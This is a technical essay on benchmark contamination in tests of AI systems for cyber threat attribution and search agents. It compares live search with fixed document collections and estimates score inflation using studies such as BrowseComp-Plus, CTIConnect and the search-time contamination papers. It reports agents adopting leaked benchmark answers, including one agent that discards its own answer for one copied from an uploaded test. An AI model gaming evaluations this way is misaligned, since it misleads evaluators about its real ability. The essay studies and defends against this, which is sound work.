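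The study is good evidence that retrieval can supply facts a model never learned. It is weaker evidence for live web search, because the documents came from a fixed store, and it doesn't show that retrieval improves attribution. Checking each statement only required finding a single CVE entry and reading it correctly. Matching the CVE number helped because, like a search for a file hash, it led straight to the document with the answer. Retrieving such a document is appropriate in a lookup task, but it can leak the answer in an attribution test.

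### When the conclusion is already online

The main objection to leaving search on is that a high score may only show that the system found the published conclusion. In the Ivanti case, a system that copies "UNC5221" from Mandiant's report gets the same score as one that infers it from the SPAWN malware.

Unrestricted search is also less realistic than it first looks. An analyst examining a compromised Ivanti device on 20 December 2024 could search the web, but the pages published in January 2025 did not exist yet. A model tested today with unrestricted search is in a position closer to that of an analyst who joins the case a month later and needs to know what others have concluded.

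One option is to accept the leakage and reward search openly. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI agents that search the web, treats accurate citation as integral and excludes systems that can't do it reliably. A threat intelligence test could likewise require the published attribution, the supporting pages and any serious disagreement. For the Ivanti incident, a good answer would cite Mandiant's attribution to UNC5221 and mention Unit 42's reservations. This test would suit a team that wants help digesting public reports, as long as nobody presents the score as a measure of the ability to attribute new attacks.

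The other reply is to block only the pages that give the conclusion. Testers would remove Mandiant's report and The Record's story but leave the other three pages, so the system could still find the history of SPAWN and reason from it. The test would keep most of its realism and could still support the original claim about attribution. If the blocking works, this is the better reply for an attribution test.

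It is hard to remove every copy of the conclusion without also removing the evidence for it. For example, blocking every page that contains "UNC5221" would remove many copies of Mandiant's finding, but it would also remove the April 2024 article, which is the most useful piece of fair evidence in the case.

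## The case for a fixed document collection

A fixed document collection doesn't change, and every tested system searches the same one. The main argument for using one is that a tester with enough patience can list every document in it that gives away the culprit in a past attack, which nobody can do for the live web. The system still has to look for evidence and decide what to trust, so the test includes much of the work that a test without search leaves out. Researchers can repeat the test a year later on the same documents. When a system names the right group, they can also check whether any document it could have found simply stated the answer.

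### How BrowseComp-Plus separates the search engine from the model

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues built a fixed document collection for it in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue in the question. o3 produced usable evidence for 1,142 questions. The team dropped 137 of these because it couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue and looking for replacements where the evidence fell short. After this review, 830 questions remained, about two thirds of the original set.

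A collection with only supporting pages would make the search too easy. The team therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved up to 100 Google results for each simpler one. The collection has 100,195 documents. An average question has 76 distractors and about six evidence documents, roughly three of which contain the final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested each model without retrieval, with BM25 (a keyword search), and with an embedding model called Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

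| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Newer models have replaced the ones compared here, but the comparison still shows why the documents and the search engine need to stay the same. GPT-4.1 with embedding search beat gpt-oss-120B with keyword search, 35.4% to 28.7%. When both models used the same search engine, gpt-oss-120B won with either type of search. If two laboratories had each tested one model with its own search engine, they could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

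When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its errors when searching therefore came from not getting the right text. The search engine caused only some of these errors, because the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

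The no-retrieval column is a check for training contamination. Chen and colleagues suggest that BrowseComp may have been in the training data for o3 and GPT-5, since these models answered many more questions without retrieval than the others did. The two models may also have broader knowledge, and a fixed collection can't separate the two explanations.

BrowseComp-Plus includes documents that contain the answer because finding them is the task. For an attribution test, the tester would have to remove those documents and keep the background evidence. It would then be worth repeating the 93.5% check by giving an analyst everything that remains. If the analyst can't solve the case, the question mostly measures guessing.

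### CTIConnect and its predecessor

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) already provides a fixed collection for threat intelligence. It combines 321 threat reports from 35 sources with four public catalogues: CVE, ATT&CK, CWE (types of software weakness) and CAPEC (common patterns of attack). Its predecessor, CTIArena (October 2025), also compared closed-book answers with answers from supplied knowledge.

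CTIConnect has 1,860 questions. The main experiment tested ten models on 691 of them. Each model answered with basic retrieval and with retrieval adapted to the task, and on most tasks also closed-book. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The first three rows use F1, which is high only if a model gives most of the right answers and few wrong ones. For the last row, a language model compared the answers with a reference.

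| Task | Closed-book | Basic retrieval | Adapted retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries between catalogues | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Tagging report passages with ATT&CK techniques | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Tagging report passages with weakness types | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Combining several vendors' reports | Not tested | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The jump from 0.05 to 0.97 mostly reflects successful lookup, and some of the lookups may have been very easy. In the paper's illustration of the collection, a vulnerability's record includes the identifier of its weakness type, which the model has to give in one task. Cheng and colleagues don't describe removing this field, so basic retrieval may have returned the answer along with the record.

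Retrieval can also make answers worse. On technique tagging, five of the ten models scored lower with basic retrieval than with none. GPT-5's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74, because models tend to copy wrongly retrieved techniques into their answers. Its score rose to 0.90 when the model first split the passage into single actions and searched for each one. A closed-book test would not have shown either effect.

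Cheng and colleagues call the tagging tasks "entity attribution", but they mean attribution to a technique or weakness. None of the nine tasks requires identifying the group that carried out an attack. CTIConnect is good evidence that researchers can build a fixed collection for threat intelligence, but it doesn't show that such a collection would be free of leaks in a test of attributing attacks to groups.

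### Old pages in a new order

Forecasting researchers have a similar problem, because the outcome of any past event is online. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) had models forecast events that had already happened, using web pages saved before the outcome, a method they call pastcasting. Each of their several hundred questions came with tens of thousands of pages, and the results were comparable to forecasts of events that were still undecided.

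*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. This edition can detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Such small differences would be hard to interpret if the available documents changed between runs.

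The search tool, RetroSearch, imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, RetroSearch sends each query to a live search service and drops every result that has no saved copy. A small language model then writes new snippets from the saved text, and the agent receives the results in Google's format.

The agent therefore reads old pages in an order set by a present-day search engine. Suppose someone tests it in December on the invented port attack of March 2026, and it searches for fake berth schedules. By then, dozens of articles about the attack might link to an obscure 2024 post on Copper Wren's fake port documents, so the search engine ranks that post first. In March, the post might have been on the sixth page of results. The agent reads nothing written after the attack, but later articles have still moved the best clue to the top of its results.

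The match with live forecasts suggests that this bias is modest for general news. It could be larger in threat intelligence, where one highly ranked old report may be enough to identify a group. Testers can avoid it by running their own search engine. *FutureSim* (2026) does this, letting agents search 7.36 million news articles by keyword and meaning, up to a simulated date. The ranking then doesn't depend on what people linked to afterwards, although the search is less like what an analyst would use.

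### Why removing the test report is not enough

A saved collection can't pick up new leaks, but it may have contained some from the start. Holding back the test reports, as Rani and Shukla did for AURA, doesn't remove other vendors' reports on the same attacks.

The best evidence on how much vendors overlap comes from Suarez-Roman and colleagues, who compared the threat groups that different vendors wrote about. They used the Jaccard index. If one vendor covers the set of groups *A* and another covers *B*, it is

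$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of groups that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers. Among the 30 vendors with the most reports, the average was 23.4%, and some pairs exceeded 75%. Across all vendors, it was only 1.3%. Suarez-Roman and colleagues stress that overlap is usually low and that organisations need several vendors to get a full picture.

The 1.3% is less reassuring about leakage than it looks, because the index is low whenever two vendors differ greatly in size. If a small vendor covers two groups and a large one covers 100, including those two, the index is 2/100, or 2%, even though the large vendor covers every group the small one does. Most vendors are small, so the overall average is a poor guide to whether a particular test case has a second report. Well-known groups also attract much more coverage than most. Lazarus alone was the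 subject of 45 reports from 2020.

However, two vendors can both follow Lazarus without writing about the same attack. Suarez-Roman and colleagues also compared the victims, motives and TTPs that different vendors reported for the same group. The average similarity was never above 0.3, and it fell below 0.1 when they added indicators. Two reports on one attack would often share some indicators, so much of the overlap between vendors probably concerns different attacks by the same group.

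The study therefore doesn't give a rate of leakage per incident, but it is a reason not to assume that removing the test reports from a knowledge base drawn from public archives removes all leakage, especially if the knowledge base relies on the largest vendors. A few leaks would matter in a small test. If the system solved three of 30 cases only because of a second report on the same incident, its score would be ten percentage points too high.

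Public archives also hold many documents that repeat other people's findings. The study's final dataset of 12,723 reports includes 969 on general trends and 1,848 news articles, press releases, tutorials and similar items. One annual review can contain the answers to a dozen test cases.

A filter on the culprit's name would also miss some reports, because groups go by many names. Suarez-Roman and colleagues merged 205 names into 49 groups, and APT28 had 13 other names. They treated two names as equivalent only if at least three of five public lists matched them, so a filter built from their list would miss less common aliases.

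### Five steps to a clean collection

The invented port attack can illustrate a better test. The test question comes from the report of 14 April 2026, which attributes the attack to Copper Wren. A second vendor calls the same group Slate Otter.

1. **Fix a date for each case.** A natural choice is the day someone captured the evidence, here 12 March 2026, when a port saved the malicious attachment. The tester should keep only copies saved by that day, since a page's publication date doesn't reveal later edits. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, has a similar gate that hides evidence from after a simulated date.

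2. **Group reports by incident.** Shared hashes, domains, malware names, victims and dates help to link reports, once the tester has matched up the groups' aliases. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to reduce each report to a list of standardised names, which cost about $24 for 321 reports with GPT-4o and $1.40 with GPT-4o mini. At those rates, processing AURA's 2,229 reports would cost about $170 or $10. A person should still check doubtful links, because separate attacks can share malware.

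3. **Exclude the whole group of reports.** This includes any report published before the case date that already names the culprit.

4. **Remove later summaries.** Annual reviews, profiles of threat groups and catalogue entries often mention an attack in a single line. If a version from before the case date exists, the tester can use that instead.

5. **Search for surviving copies.** The tester searches what is left for every hash, domain, malware name and alias. Analysts often write a domain as berth-plan[.]example so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and a search for the normal spelling would miss this. Finally, the tester runs the actual test question through the system's own retriever and reads the top results.

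Applied to an archive of eight documents, the steps give the following result.

| Document | Listed date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Copper Wren's fake port documents | June 2024 | Keep |
| Profile of Slate Otter, which the vendor updated in June 2026 to mention the port attack | November 2025 | Keep only a copy saved before the case date (steps 1 and 4) |
| Report on another group that attacks shipping companies | February 2026 | Keep |
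| Blog post on the first fake schedules, sent to a ferry company, blaming Slate Otter | 5 March 2026 | Remove (step 3) |
| Source of the test question | 14 April 2026 | Remove (steps 1 and 3) |
| Second vendor's report, using the name Slate Otter | May 2026 | Remove (steps 1 and 3) |
| Half-year review with one line on BILGEPUMP and Copper Wren | July 2026 | Remove (steps 1 and 4) |
| List of the attack's file hashes, headed "Copper Wren", with the wrong date | August 2025 | Remove (step 5) |

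Filtering by listed date alone would have kept the updated profile, the ferry post and the misdated list. After all five steps, the system can still connect the fake berth schedule with Copper Wren's earlier habits, and it has one plausible wrong suspect to rule out. A test of realistic casework could also keep the ferry post, since an analyst on 12 March could have read it.

The first step removes most leaks when each case has its own date. It is less useful when one knowledge base serves cases from several years, because a report written after one attack may be fair background for a later one. The other four steps then matter more, and the tester has to apply them to every case.

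The tester also needs to publish the rule for marking answers. In this archive, "Slate Otter" should count as correct, but a strict comparison with the source report would mark it wrong. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) tested ten systems that extract facts from threat reports, marking their output on the same documents under eight different rules. The choice of rule changed which system scored higher in 11 of the 45 pairs.

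### What a fixed collection costs

Gaps in coverage are the most immediate problem. Suarez-Roman and colleagues checked 376 reports that leading vendors published in 2021 and found only 217 of them (57.7%) in their own dataset, even though it draws on ten public sources. The dataset has far fewer reports from recent years because the sources had not kept up. Its part on attacks and groups has 1,598 reports from 2022, 79 from 2024 and six from 2025. Public archives therefore have far less material on the recent cases that make better tests than on cases from years that current models have probably seen in training. Anyone testing on recent cases will have to collect many of the background documents themselves.

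A small collection can also make retrieval look better than it is. According to *CTIFoundry*, CTIConnect's released collection has 3,011 CVE entries, while the full catalogue has more than 200,000. A system that finds the right entry among 3,011 may do worse on the full catalogue, which has many more entries it could mistake for the right one.

A fixed collection needs regular updates because new models keep learning about old cases. *Bench to the Future* appeared in June 2025 and was in its third edition by the summer of 2026. The new edition's 2,386 questions are set in late April and May 2026, but one of the models that FutureSearch tested on them, Claude Opus 5, already had a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. With a threat intelligence collection, the tester also has to redo the grouping by incident whenever they add reports, because some may describe attacks that are already in the test.

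A fixed collection also makes search less realistic. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that frozen snapshots match neither the coverage of the live web nor the way agents interact with it. Available comparisons suggest this matters less than one might expect. Bosse et al. (2025) gave agents 89 web research tasks, and agents using saved pages performed about as well as agents using the live web. On BrowseComp, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, between its two scores on the fixed collection.

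Neither comparison involved attribution, where much of the searching is done in databases. Antil and Singh traced Lazarus partly through passive DNS, which an analyst can query for any address. A tester could save the replies to Antil and Singh's queries, but a collection with only those replies would lead the system through the same steps they took. It would also need replies for many irrelevant addresses, much as BrowseComp-Plus needed distractors.

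One compromise is to add some live search to the saved documents. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an offline archive with live search results screened for later information. Retrieval improved the forecasts of all eight models tested, in every retrieval setting. The live results help fill gaps in the archive, but any later information the screening misses can still leak the answer.

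## How much live search inflates scores

Live search is a reasonable choice only if leaks add little to the score. Researchers have measured the effect on general-knowledge and medical questions, where leaks add anywhere from a fraction of a point to perhaps five points. The increase depends on how many questions the search finds leaked answers to, and how many of those the system would otherwise have got wrong.

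### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on three sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 hard questions written by experts in over a hundred subjects. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and the agents answered each four times. All three tests are on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. HLE and GPQA are behind an access gate there, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers.

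Han and colleagues logged every web address that an agent retrieved and flagged an answer if an address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test, such as "gpqa". This check is easy to run but crude. For HLE, it matched the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it did not confirm that the page contained the question. It also missed every copy on other sites, which they name as the study's main limitation.

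| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues summarise the rate as about 3%, which fits HLE best. Across all runs, 543 of 25,719 answers (2.1%) were flagged. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

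In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), found a different answer in an uploaded copy of the test, and gave that instead. To measure the effect of such finds, the team reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by roughly 15 percentage points. Both runs used the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop.

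They also ran the full tests under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Accuracy on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything else | Slightly below default |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the test's release | Below default, but well above no search |
| Only Hugging Face | That site alone | Well below the date cutoff |
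| No search | Nothing | Far below default |

With search on, Sonar Deep Research roughly tripled its score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The date cutoff removed more, which suggests that pages published after a test's release also helped. Some of these may have been discussions or copies of the questions on other sites, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

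GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition. The agents could already answer most of the questions from memory and reasoning, so a page with the answer helped them little.

### The share affected times the accuracy gained

A 15-point drop on a few questions has a small effect on the whole score. To work out the effect, let *s* be the share of questions for which the search finds a leaked answer. Let *a*₁ be the system's accuracy on those questions with the leak, and *a*₀ its accuracy on the same questions with only the leak removed. On all the other questions its accuracy is *b* in both cases. The inflation is the difference between the two overall scores:

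$$\big[s\,a_1+(1-s)\,b\big]-\big[s\,a_0+(1-s)\,b\big]=s\,(a_1-a_0)$$

The terms with *b* cancel, so inflation equals the share of affected questions times the accuracy gained on them. For Sonar Pro on HLE, that is 3.36% times 15 points, or about half a point. This estimate is rough because the 15 points is a rounded summary. It is much smaller than the 2.2 points by which OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on HLE, but it could reverse a closer ranking.

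In a hypothetical threat test with 30 cases, search finds the source report for 12. The system names the right group in six of those 12 cases without the reports and in 11 with them. The reports therefore affect 40% of cases and raise accuracy on those cases by 5/12, or 41.7 points, which inflates the overall score by 16.7 points. This matches the five extra correct answers divided by all 30 cases.

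Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, after improving its checks, the company found 11 BrowseComp questions that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, eight answers were still right, so the leaks had raised the score on them by 3/11, or 27.3 points. Multiplying that gain by the questions' 0.87% share of the 1,266-question test gives 0.24 points, which matches Anthropic's published correction from 86.81% to 86.57%.

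For a single-agent version, Anthropic skipped the rerun and marked three flagged answers wrong. This also lowered the score by 0.24 points, but it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the three without the leak. Marking the 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score by 0.87 points, more than three times as much as the rerun did.

Even the rerun may overstate the effect a little. All 11 answers were right the first time, and a model that gets 87% of questions right would miss one or two of 11 typical questions on a second attempt anyway. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning every flagged question, including those the agent had got wrong. But Anthropic's correction covers only leaks that its earlier checks had missed, so it doesn't measure how much an unguarded search would have added to the score.

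### Three grades of contamination in medical tests

A web address alone doesn't show whether an agent saw the answer, so *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study by researchers at Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University, also examined the pages. The team ran an open Alibaba agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on 6,803 questions from six medical tests and sorted its findings into three grades.

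| Grade | What the agent retrieved | How the team detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result that points to the test or to a site with exam questions | Matching web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer | The longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, divided by the question's length |
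| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and the correct answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looking for the exact question with the answer beside it |

The researchers compared only the last detector with human judgement. On 160 questions from Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical licensing exams, every leak it flagged was real, and it found 83.3% of the leaks that people found. The 83.3% is based on at most 12 leaks, because the detector flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets (a turn is one round of reasoning followed by a search or a page visit). On MedQA, another set of licensing exam questions, 94.9% of the flagged leaks were real, but nobody checked how many the detector missed.

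The address patterns are much looser. They include the bare words "test" and "question", so a hospital's page about blood tests could count as benchmark metadata. This may be why reaching a benchmark-related page did not by itself raise accuracy. On four of the tests, the agent scored higher on questions with such a page among the search results than on the rest, but on the other two it scored lower. On MedQA, it correctly answered 88.0% of the questions with such a page and 92.8% of the others.

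Finding the question without its answer didn't reliably help either. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent got 61.7% right when it had found the question's context but no answer, and 84.4% when it had found only metadata. The questions in the first group were probably harder, since rereading a question is unlikely to lower accuracy that much.

The team compared the agent's provisional answers just before and just after it retrieved an explicit answer. On MedMCQA this happened in 769 turns, and the share of correct provisional answers rose from 19.25% to 79.45%. Some web pages listed the answer options in a different order, which could mislead the agent, and it sometimes needed another turn or two to correct itself.

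The team also modelled how soon the agent reached a correct answer. Once the agent had retrieved an explicit answer, its chance of reaching a correct one at any given turn was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the test. Once it had retrieved metadata, that chance was lower on five of the six tests.

### What search adds besides leaked answers

The researchers also ran all six tests with search off. HLE-149 in the table is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

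| Test | Questions | Explicit answer found | Search off | Search on | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
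| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 |

MedXpertQA provides the clearest evidence that leakage doesn't explain the whole gain from search. The agent found explicit answers to 23 of the benchmark's questions and got 17 of those right. Even if it would have missed all 17 without the leaked answers, they account for only 0.7 points of the 12.2-point gain. The detector may have missed some leaks, but it would have had to miss the great majority for leakage to explain the rest. Most of the gain probably came from legitimate use of search to find ordinary medical information.

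*ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks, shows a similar result in a setting where the useful documents are known. Removing the documents supplied with each task lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini by 9.4 to 11.9 points. Web search recovered 4.1 to 7.0 points because the models found some relevant documents themselves. A tester who compared only the scores with and without search might have mistaken this recovery for leakage.

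MedMCQA is harder to interpret because the agent found explicit answers for 24.3% of the questions. Multiplying that share by the 60.2-point gain, from 19.25% to 79.45%, gives 14.6 points, almost exactly the difference between search on and search off. This would suggest that leakage explains nearly all of the difference, but the calculation may be too simple.

That calculation uses the wrong starting accuracy. The researchers marked a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer, which is often the case in the middle of a search. The 19.25% is therefore far below what the agent would have scored by finishing the question without the leak. The rule requires accuracy on final answers, but the team never reran the affected questions with the leaks removed.

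The inflation can still be roughly estimated. The agent's final answers were right on 481 of the 507 affected questions, or 94.9%. If it would have got 72.5% right without the leak, as it did on the whole test with search off, the gain on these questions is 22.4 points and the inflation is 5.4 points. If it would have got 84.4% right, as it did with search on when it found only metadata, the inflation is 2.6 points. Both estimates assume that the affected questions were about as hard as the ones used for comparison.

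The study's headline figure, inflation of up to 4% on HLE questions, is less convincing. It seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. But the agent found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most 2.0 points. It scored 27.3% even on questions with only metadata leakage, so the questions with and without metadata leakage probably differed in difficulty.

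The difference between scores with and without search can also understate leakage, because search sometimes makes answers worse. In CTIConnect, basic retrieval did so for half of the models that tagged attack techniques. Suppose that in a 30-case test, leaked reports correct five wrong attributions while misleading pages turn four right ones wrong. The score rises by only one case, or 3.3 percentage points, although the leaks added 16.7.

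### When the affected questions are harder

Comparing affected with unaffected questions in a single run takes less effort than running the test again, but it works only if the two groups are equally hard. The two versions of the invented threat test below show how wrong the comparison can be. In both, the leak turns five wrong answers right.

| | Affected cases, leak removed | Affected cases, with leak | Unaffected cases |
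|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 6 of 12 (50%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Affected cases harder | 2 of 12 (17%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The overall score rises from 15 to 20 out of 30 in both versions. If the affected and unaffected cases are equally difficult, a tester who sees only the last two columns would correctly estimate a gain of 42 points. If the affected cases are harder, the same tester would find that the system scored 14 points lower on them than on the unaffected cases, and might conclude that the leak did no harm.

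Something like this happened with GPQA. Agents did no better on questions where they retrieved a copy of the test than on other questions, and in some cases they did slightly worse. But when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, Sonar Deep Research lost accuracy, which the simple comparison had hidden.

Affected questions may be harder than unaffected ones, because an agent that can't find an answer tends to keep searching, and each extra search is another chance to come across a leak. In threat intelligence, affected questions could also be easier, because famous attacks have more pages about them and are easier to recognise from memory. Comparing scores on affected and unaffected questions would then exaggerate the effect of the leak.

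### What carries over to threat attribution

No published study seems to have run threat attribution on the same cases with search on and search off, so the amount by which live search inflates attribution scores is probably unmeasured. Rani and Shukla tested AURA only with search off. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists MAD-AGENT, which uses threat intelligence tools to attribute malware to families, and CFA-Bench, which tests attribution in controlled scenarios. It doesn't mention such a comparison for either. Cheng and colleagues compared answers with and without retrieval, but not on naming the group behind an attack.

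Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTONE*, came closest to measuring how much live search inflates scores. They re-enacted 27 attacks from published threat reports on isolated machines, recorded the system logs, and asked a language model to explain what had happened. The model named the attack in 32% of cases when it worked from only the relevant part of the logs, and in 91% when it worked from the text of threat reports that the system had retrieved for those logs.

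The collection of 713 reports included the ones behind each re-enactment, about two per case. When Huang and colleagues removed these, their full system left the attack unnamed 89% of the time. This is partly by design, since the system should name an attack only if it has supporting evidence, but it also means that most of the correct names depended on the source reports. The system is meant to find the right report, but in a test of independent reasoning, finding it would be a leak that inflates the score by 59 points.

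The source reports were also easy to find. Plain keyword search using the attack's own traces ranked a source report first in 85% of cases, partly because the logs and the report shared names. Enlarging the collection to 31,563 reports lowered the average of 1/rank only from 0.89 to 0.82. This average is 1 if a source report always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

These numbers can't replace a measurement of live search. The web is far larger than either collection, and the model had to name the attack or its malware, not the group responsible. A report on the MedusaLocker ransomware uses that name throughout but may name the group responsible only once, with medium confidence, or not at all.

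The rule for calculating inflation in other fields also applies to cyber threat tests, because it is only arithmetic. The finding that agents usually adopt an explicit answer once they have one probably applies too. The 3% rate does not, because it measures how often agents found uploaded copies of a test, while a threat question usually comes from a report that is still on its publisher's website.

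PubMedQA is a better parallel because its questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a public database of medical papers. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that can search PubMed, found leaked answers for 65 or 78 of 100 PubMedQA questions (the paper gives both figures) and for none of 100 MedQA questions. Leakage depended on whether the agent could search the material the questions came from. An attribution test built from public reports has the same problem when it is run with live search.

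Each leak may also inflate scores more in attribution than in medical question answering. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, because its score without search left little room for improvement. Attribution leaves more room, since a system has to name one group out of hundreds, without a list of four options, and AURA's best score was 63%. Aliases and disagreements between vendors would reduce the effect, since a system might copy a name that the marking rule doesn't accept.

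The detectors would need rebuilding to work on tests of past cyber incidents. The medical study counts a page as giving an explicit answer only if it repeats the exact wording of the question. It would therefore class the second vendor's report on the invented port attack as legitimate background, even though that report reveals the culprit. The definition used by Han and colleagues has a similar gap, because it covers only clues derived from the test itself, while vendors usually write their reports before the test exists. A researcher who used either method could find almost no contamination in a heavily contaminated test.

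The evidence suggests that live search would inflate attribution scores by much more than the half point seen on HLE, at least when the source reports are easy to find.

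## Whether date filters, blocked sites and log checks keep answers out

Testers who leave live search on can try to keep the answer from the system during the test, or check the logs for it afterwards. The usual safeguard is a date filter, which is meant to limit search results to pages from before a chosen cutoff. Date filters fail too often to protect a test by themselves. Combining several safeguards works much better, but the evidence for this comes from forecasting, where a leak is easier to define than in attribution.

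### Pages that pass a date filter

In the invented port attack, a filter set to 12 March 2026 should hide the April report that names Copper Wren. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such filters are unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the date on them, sidebars and comments on an old page can show new material, and sometimes the search engine has no record of when a page first appeared. In one of their examples, a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

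El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches let later information through. They used 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The team ran these on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

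OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4 for leakage. For each score, the table gives the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

| Score | What the page reveals from after the cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or nothing relevant | | |
| 1 | Something on the topic that doesn't help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
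| 3 | Strong evidence, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained some later information. The model's scores matched those of two human labellers on 76.1% of 134 pages (counting 0 and 1 as equal), and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so the figures are reasonable estimates. They describe the worst page out of about 100, so a system that reads only ten pages would encounter fewer leaks.

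Leakage was higher for older cutoff dates. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because publishers had had less time to update the newer pages.

### How much the leaking pages helped

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

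The test used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave the answer. Without any pages, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 (lower is better). With only clean pages, about 74 per question, it scored 0.242. With only the leaking pages, those scored 3 or 4, it had about five per question and scored 0.108. Always giving the right outcome a 51% probability would produce about the same score as the clean pages did, and 67% would produce about the same score as the leaking pages.

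The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 is probably larger than the inflation in an ordinary test, because the team chose questions that had a leak and the model saw the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones a search would also return. However, the clean pages hardly helped, so any improvement in forecasts from date-filtered search on these questions would have come mostly from leakage.

### Four ways past the filter

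El Lahib and colleagues describe four mechanisms, and each has a plausible counterpart in threat intelligence. The port-attack examples below are hypothetical, but the Mandiant case is real.

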